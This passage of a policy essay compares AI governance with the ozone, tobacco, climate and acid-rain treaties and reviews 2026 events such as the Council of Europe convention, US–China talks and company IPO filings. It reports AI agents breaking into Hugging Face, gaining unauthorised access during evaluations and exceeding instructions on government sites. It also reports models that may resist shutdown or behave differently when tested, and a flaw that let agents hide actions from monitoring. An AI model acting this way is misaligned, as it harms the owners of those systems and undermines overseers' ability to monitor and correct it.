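Most governments obey most of their treaties, but that may be because the treaties require little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how much it requires countries to change what they would otherwise have done. Suppose a country would have cut its emissions by 30% anyway. If a treaty requires a 30% cut, the country complies but the treaty changes nothing. If a treaty requires 60% and the country cuts 50%, it breaks the treaty but cuts 20 percentage points more than it would have without it. Downs and his colleagues argued that deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and therefore need stronger enforcement.

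The main opposing view, from the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, is that countries usually break treaties because the rules are unclear or they lack the means to comply, so help works better than punishment. The ozone treaty offers some support for both views, since its members restrict trade with non-members and also pay poorer countries to comply. It is uncertain how much the treaty changed what countries did. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early CFC cuts voluntarily. The complete phase-out went much further, but every country joined the treaty, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

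Evidence on treaties in general is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on other subjects, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make them more effective.

A 2019 *BMJ* study by Hoffman and another group of colleagues tested the tobacco convention's effect on cigarette consumption, using data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that accounted for over 95% of the world total. Worldwide consumption per adult did not fall any faster after 2003. In high-income countries, yearly consumption per adult was more than 1,000 cigarettes below what earlier trends predicted, but in low- and middle-income countries it was more than 500 above.

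Gravely and colleagues (2017) compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell by an extra 1.6 percentage points, on average, for each additional measure in the tobacco convention that a country had fully adopted. Governments that were already determined to reduce smoking may have adopted more measures, which could explain part of this difference. Many countries adopted the measures years after 2003, so a test that looks for a change in 2003 could miss some of the benefit. Together, the studies suggest that tobacco laws reduce smoking but leave it unclear how many countries passed them because of the convention.

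### International agreements on AI

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the treaty took two years and that the European Union and 11 other states took part. Members must ensure that AI systems do not undermine democratic institutions, so the convention covers some slow harms as well as sudden ones.

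The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has not yet taken effect. Five signatories must ratify it, including three Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so four more signatories must ratify, including three members.

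The convention also requires little change from the EU, which declared that it would apply the duties to companies through its existing AI Act. It could require more of signatories without such a law, but each can choose between applying the convention's own rules to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention exempts national defence and most research on AI systems not yet available for use. Like the exemption for feedstocks, the research exemption is based on the assumption that little harm escapes during development, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

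The United Nations has started with a scientific panel and meetings on AI governance, but no treaty. The panel of 40 experts published a preliminary report in July 2026 and will publish its first full assessment in 2027. It warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for effective safeguards, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that July and will meet again in New York in May 2027.

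This arrangement provides much of what the Vienna Convention did in 1985, but the Dialogue cannot set limits. Its leaders must seek "common understandings" on priorities before a UN review in September 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they acknowledge that countries still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

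The United States and China also announced a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and have agreed to set up a direct channel for notifying each other of serious incidents (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer co-ordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

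The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The current US government rejects global rules but may still accept a narrow agreement with China.

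### Proposals for an AI framework convention

In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. It would cover sharing AI's benefits and reducing its global risks, with protocols for specific problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes limiting training computation in the first treaty, led by the United States and China. This would save years if the two governments agreed, but they would have to make the hardest concession first.

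Cihon and colleagues describe a middle course, in which governments negotiate separate treaties on particular issues so that powerful countries can join at least some of them. They warn that an inadequate central institution could be worse than none, because it might block better efforts.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade limits similar to the ozone treaty's. An international body would certify countries that regulate AI adequately. Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. This could work because few countries can make the most advanced chips. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and The Straits Times reports new friction over those restrictions (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).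 If the restrictions stay in place whatever China agrees to, members cannot offer China access to chips as a reward for joining.

### How long the two steps take

The table includes Europe's acid rain treaties, which followed the same pattern. Their first protocol, in 1984, covered only funding for monitoring, so the table uses the 1985 protocol that limited sulphur emissions.

| Subject | Framework adopted | First protocol with controls adopted | Protocol in force | Years from framework to protocol in force |
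|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 4 |
| Acid rain | 1979 | 1985 | 1987 | 8 |
| Climate change | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 | 13 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | 2012 | 2018 | 15 |

The average wait is ten years, though the tobacco figure is too high because that convention itself imposed binding duties from 2005. If governments began negotiating a worldwide AI convention after the UN review in September 2027 and took two years, as the Council of Europe did, binding limits would take effect in about 2033 at the pace of the ozone treaties, or 2039 at the average pace. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that its experts disagreed about whether serious harm could come within a few years or was decades away. The two-step route would be much too slow in the first case but useful in the second.

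A numerical limit could also be out of date before it took effect. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving every eight months. If that continued, developers would need only a sixty-fourth as much after the four years the ozone treaties took. An AI convention would therefore need an adjustment procedure even more than the ozone treaty did. Negotiators could also have the protocol ready for signature with the convention, which would remove one round of negotiation.

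Governments can act much faster when the duty is narrow and a disaster has just happened. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it took effect in October. The planned US–China incident channel has a similar purpose, so the two countries could later open it to others without waiting for a general AI treaty.

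An incident channel would not detect a gradual loss of jobs or human influence, because there may be no incident to report. For those harms, the Vienna Convention's modest first step is a better model. Governments could agree to collect the same records of AI use and its effects, and give them to the UN panel while negotiations over limits continue. The countries that are willing could start first.

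## Where the comparison with advanced AI holds and where it fails

Slow harms seldom produce a single event that forces governments to act. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents dramatic enough to test whether this is also true of AI. The incidents changed what companies did and what politicians talked about, but by early December neither Congress nor any international body had responded with a binding rule on the safety of advanced models.

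### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic has also disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations for which it had deliberately removed safeguards (Eastern Eye, *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*). In September OpenAI said that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case agents found public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents on government sites did not appear to expose anything confidential.

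That month a research model also used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company tightened security and blocked internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

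The 11-day pause lasted about a twelfth of METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days. It gave engineers time to fix security flaws but was too short to be useful to legislators.

### When a shock produces a law

Birkland found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda, but an issue can stay on the agenda for years without leading to a law. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a major change usually needs a problem that people recognise, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. The opportunity ends when attention moves elsewhere.

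Researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, looked for similar conditions in three crises: the financial crisis of 2008, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. They conclude that a shock is most likely to lead to lasting rules if:

1. people agree on what went wrong;
2. it harms all the major powers about equally, so none can blame another or gain an advantage;
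3. it happens in a field whose experts people already trust;
4. institutions that can co-ordinate a response already exist.

The financial crisis met all four conditions. COVID-19 killed millions of people but met few of them, and it led to few lasting international rules or institutions. The WannaCry cyberattack met more of them than COVID-19 did, but not all. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but almost no new international rules followed because no institution had the authority to make them.

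The AI incidents most resemble WannaCry. Cybersecurity has trusted experts, and they responded with patches, warnings and closer monitoring. But the incidents did not harm the major powers equally, few institutions were ready to act, and people disagreed about whether they had seen a contained accident or an early sign of losing control. The comparison is only suggestive, since Chatham House drew its conditions from the same three crises it uses to illustrate them.

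It is also too early to judge whether the incidents will lead to a law. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and the main American banking reform came 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

### What had changed by December 2026

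Companies changed first. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access, and six companies signed the White House accord. Several states and nonprofits sued for stronger limits.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's July disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another member wanted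 to add rules on containing AI systems to that act because of the same attack. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that Congress had almost no chance left to pass anything before the November elections.

Democrats then won both houses and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, which is difficult but conceivable. The Republican senator Ted Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

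In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many of these voters were worried about runaway agents and how many about their electricity bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. It is much easier to campaign against a data centre than against the behaviour of a model, because a data centre is a large building that people live near.

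The new binding federal rules had other aims. On 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up approval of energy and infrastructure projects. Officials said it would help companies build data centres, though new data centres must pay for or generate the extra electricity they need (Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). In November the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. No new treaty followed the incidents, although the United States and China plan a channel for reporting such incidents to each other.

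So the premise that no single moment will force action has held so far, though the new Congress could disprove it. Even then, the resulting law would probably address only the kind of event that prompted it. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on tankers but did nothing about the carbon dioxide from burning the oil they carried. A shutdown power would likewise do nothing for graduates who can't find work or users who slowly lose confidence in their own judgement.

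### Point by point

The table compares AI with four older harms. The last row describes what people knew about each older harm when the first lasting rules arrived, and what they know about AI now.

| | Tobacco | Climate change | Antibiotic resistance | Ozone depletion | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Few | Many | Few makers, many users | Few | Few makers, many users |
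| Substitutes | Quitting, other nicotine products | Good for electricity, weaker elsewhere | Few new drugs | Good within years | Mostly people or weaker models |
| Benefits | Small | Very large | Very large | Modest | Large |
| Military value | Little | High | Little | Little | High |
| Reversible | Partly | Not for centuries | Partly | Over decades | Unknown |
| Evidence of harm | Observed | Mainly forecast | Partly observed | Forecast | Minor harms observed, gravest ones forecast |

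**Speed.** After the first solid evidence of harm, the activities behind the older harms took 15 to about 55 years to halve, where they have halved at all. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would double 42 times in the 15 years that leaded petrol took and 153 times in tobacco's 55. Starting from a 12-hour task, 42 doublings would lead to a task of about 53 trillion hours, more than all the world's current workers do in seven years. The trend will end before then. The calculation shows only that AI could change beyond recognition within even the shortest of these lags.

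In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), however, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on how fast organisations adopt it, and that adoption may take decades. If they are right, governments have more time than the doublings in capability imply, at least for harms from ordinary use. Governments would still need to start keeping records now and write rules that regulators can update quickly.

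**Number of producers.** AI has few producers, which makes it much closer to CFCs than to carbon dioxide. Six companies signed the accord, and Anthropic warns investors that most of the capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at a single company, TSMC (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026)). A rule on developers or chips would need to reach only a few firms, which also helped Guidance 213 succeed. This advantage may not last, because the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling. It also applies mainly to harms that developers can prevent, whereas thousands of employers decide whether to stop hiring beginners.

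DuPont had a reason to support limits on CFCs once it expected to sell replacements for them. An AI developer with a safer but equally capable model would have the same reason to support a rule requiring such models. No such model is ready, and Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on building the most advanced models. But DuPont had no finished substitute when it accepted limits either, so legislators do not need to wait for a safe design before requiring one.

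**Size and spread of benefits.** More than half of Fortune 500 companies each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). This spending reflects the gains firms expect more than the gains they have made, but it means a general limit on AI would meet opposition far beyond the companies that make it. The rules on farm antibiotics are therefore a better model here than the campaign against tobacco, because they restricted the least valuable uses first.

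AI has military value, whereas no country thought it would lose a war by giving up CFC aerosols. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) quotes Trump describing AI as a contest with China that will have "a winner" and "a loser". This rivalry helps explain which AI laws can pass. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), while the main safety bills were still waiting. Rivals are more likely to accept narrow duties that leave neither side weaker, such as reporting accidents, than broad limits.

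Some slow harms fade when people stop adding to them, as one kind of antibiotic resistance did in Danish chickens. Nobody knows whether people who have lost skills or influence to AI would recover them as easily, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied its weights. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes, which affect around a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, from existential disasters, which allow neither recovery nor a chance to learn from the mistake. It also cites research that found permanent collapse of civilisation to be extremely unlikely, which is a reason for caution about Kasirzadeh's scenario. Still, regulators usually improve rules by correcting their errors, and they should rely on this least where an error might be permanent.

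Some harms from AI have already been observed, but the gravest dangers remain forecasts. Grey and Segerie note that one public database records more than 1,000 cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm, from car crashes to biased lending. Most affected particular people or communities. Forecasts of the gravest dangers lack the kind of physics that supported the Charney report on global warming. In September an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026), but this is one informed person's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

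Governments can act on a forecast harm before they can count its victims. The United States banned most CFC aerosols years before anyone reported the ozone hole, but that ban was cheap. The precedent therefore supports cheap precautions, such as incident reports and outside tests of AI systems, much better than expensive ones.

### Executives who warn about their own product

Unlike cigarette companies, which denied for decades that their product killed people, AI executives say publicly that theirs might. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve AI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that he also warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's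 Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk echoed his call for a slowdown.

Anthropic repeated some of these warnings to investors in the registration statement for its initial public offering, first published on 26 October. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. Risk factors took up 93 of the original version's 335 pages (28%), compared with about 15% of SpaceX's earlier filing.

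The AI executives may mean what they say. Their warnings invite regulation and frighten some customers, and Florida is already using OpenAI's warnings in court. The warnings also match what some employees say when they have nothing to sell. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, for example, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The tobacco companies' private papers contradicted their public statements, but no disclosed document shows AI executives privately dismissing the dangers they describe in public.

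The warnings may instead serve the companies' interests. A firm that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is also advertising that power. Rules written with its help may burden smaller rivals, and it risks little by calling for the whole industry to slow down if everyone knows the others will refuse. The securities filing is particularly weak evidence of candour, because American law requires companies to disclose material risks and investors can sue over omissions. Long lists of risks are common in such filings, according to a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

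The blogger thezvi, who takes extinction risk seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger. Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI, the process that worries many safety researchers most.

A warning helps outsiders judge a company's sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to give it. Suppose sincere and insincere companies are equally common, and that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publish a list of dangers. Seeing the list raises the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If half of sincere companies but only a tenth of insincere ones would give up a profitable release, seeing a company do so raises the chance that it is sincere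 from 50% to 83%.

By this standard the record is mixed. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days and held back a new model after poor safety results. Anthropic let METR's staff in. But on 9 November, two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released two more versions of its leading model. The next day it amended its filing again, setting a price range at which it would receive about $84.6 billion from selling shares, partly to develop Claude further. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) adds that Anthropic had committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027.

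Those commitments matter more than anyone's sincerity. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is slightly less than the first year's bill. It had roughly $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford a pause. But during a long one it would be paying for computers it was not fully using, and shareholders would object.

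Investors will not make a company take extinction seriously either. Suppose a share will be worth $80 if all goes well. If there is a 10% chance that the company goes bankrupt, a cautious buyer should pay no more than $72. If there is instead a 10% chance that everyone dies, the buyer can still pay $80, because any money they saved would also be worthless if that happened. A high share price is therefore not evidence that extinction is unlikely. Thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's bonds.

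AI developers may be more like oil companies than cigarette companies. In 1997 John Browne, the head of BP, said that companies should consider acting on climate change before the science was conclusive. Browne may have been sincere, but BP's business was still selling oil. It cut emissions from its own operations, and within three years it had also taken over two large American oil companies, Amoco and Arco.

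Denial, and remedies for it such as forcing companies to release hidden documents, may therefore matter less for catastrophic AI risk than they did for tobacco. They could matter just as much for everyday harms, because a company that talks openly about extinction may be less open about whether its chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. In either case, outsiders need to inspect what companies do, even when the companies' warnings are truthful.

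### A harm that can respond to its regulators

Sampling the air does not change how much carbon dioxide it contains, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic told investors that this places "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge safety. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

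Bacteria are the closest older parallel. Every dose of an antibiotic favours the bacteria it cannot kill, even though bacteria do not plan. Safety tests might select models in the same way. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models, ten of them dangerous, and discards the eight dangerous ones that a test detects. Only two of the remaining 92 are dangerous, which is a great improvement, but repeating the test will never find those two. This example is simplified, and nobody has shown how often this happens in practice. It suggests that evaluators should vary their tests and keep some of them secret, whereas Keeling's measurements were valuable because he kept his method fixed and explained it to everyone.

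AI could also weaken the institutions that respond to danger. Chatham House blames the poor international response to COVID-19 partly on misinformation and distrust of experts. Grey and Segerie expect AI-generated material to make it harder to tell truth from fiction. If it does, people will be less likely to agree on what went wrong after the next shock, which is the first condition for lasting rules. The older harms mostly did not weaken people's ability to judge evidence. Smoking did not make people less able to understand research on cancer, although the tobacco industry's publicity tried to confuse them.

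Governments may also come to depend on the companies they regulate. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors whose models the US military already uses. States came to depend on tobacco companies in a similar way after the 1998 settlement, when state attorneys general defended Philip Morris's ability to pay. A defence ministry that relies on one developer would have a stronger reason to keep it in business, and gradual disempowerment would extend this dependence to much of government.

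The same abilities can strengthen institutions. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression program, which the program's maintainers have since fixed for all users. An AI system might search an archive the size of Minnesota's tobacco papers in days, and a regulator could use one to look for patterns in incident reports. Which effect is larger will depend partly on spending. Developers already buy the best systems, while most regulators have small budgets. A regulator that uses AI also needs a way to check the results without relying on the company it is investigating.

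### Whether the climate analogy helps

Kasirzadeh finds the climate analogy useful because it explains how small contributions can add up to a disaster that nobody chose. Chatham House warns that AI negotiations could fail in the same way as climate negotiations, even after a serious incident. In climate negotiations, countries dispute who is responsible and want different things, so their promises have fallen well short of what the problem requires.

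Others have reason to think the comparison misleads. If AI is mainly a military contest, as Trump's language implies, arms control is a better guide than environmental law. People who fear a sudden, irreversible catastrophe could object that governments have had three decades of summits, missed targets and corrections on climate, and would not have that time to correct their mistakes in such a catastrophe.

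These objections count strongly against treating AI as one problem with one precedent, but much less against applying lessons from climate policy to the AI harms that build up through ordinary use. For those harms, the most useful lesson may be how long countries can negotiate without reducing the quantity that matters. Climate negotiators had measurements of that quantity from the start, but nobody yet publishes a comparable series for how much people rely on AI or how it affects them.
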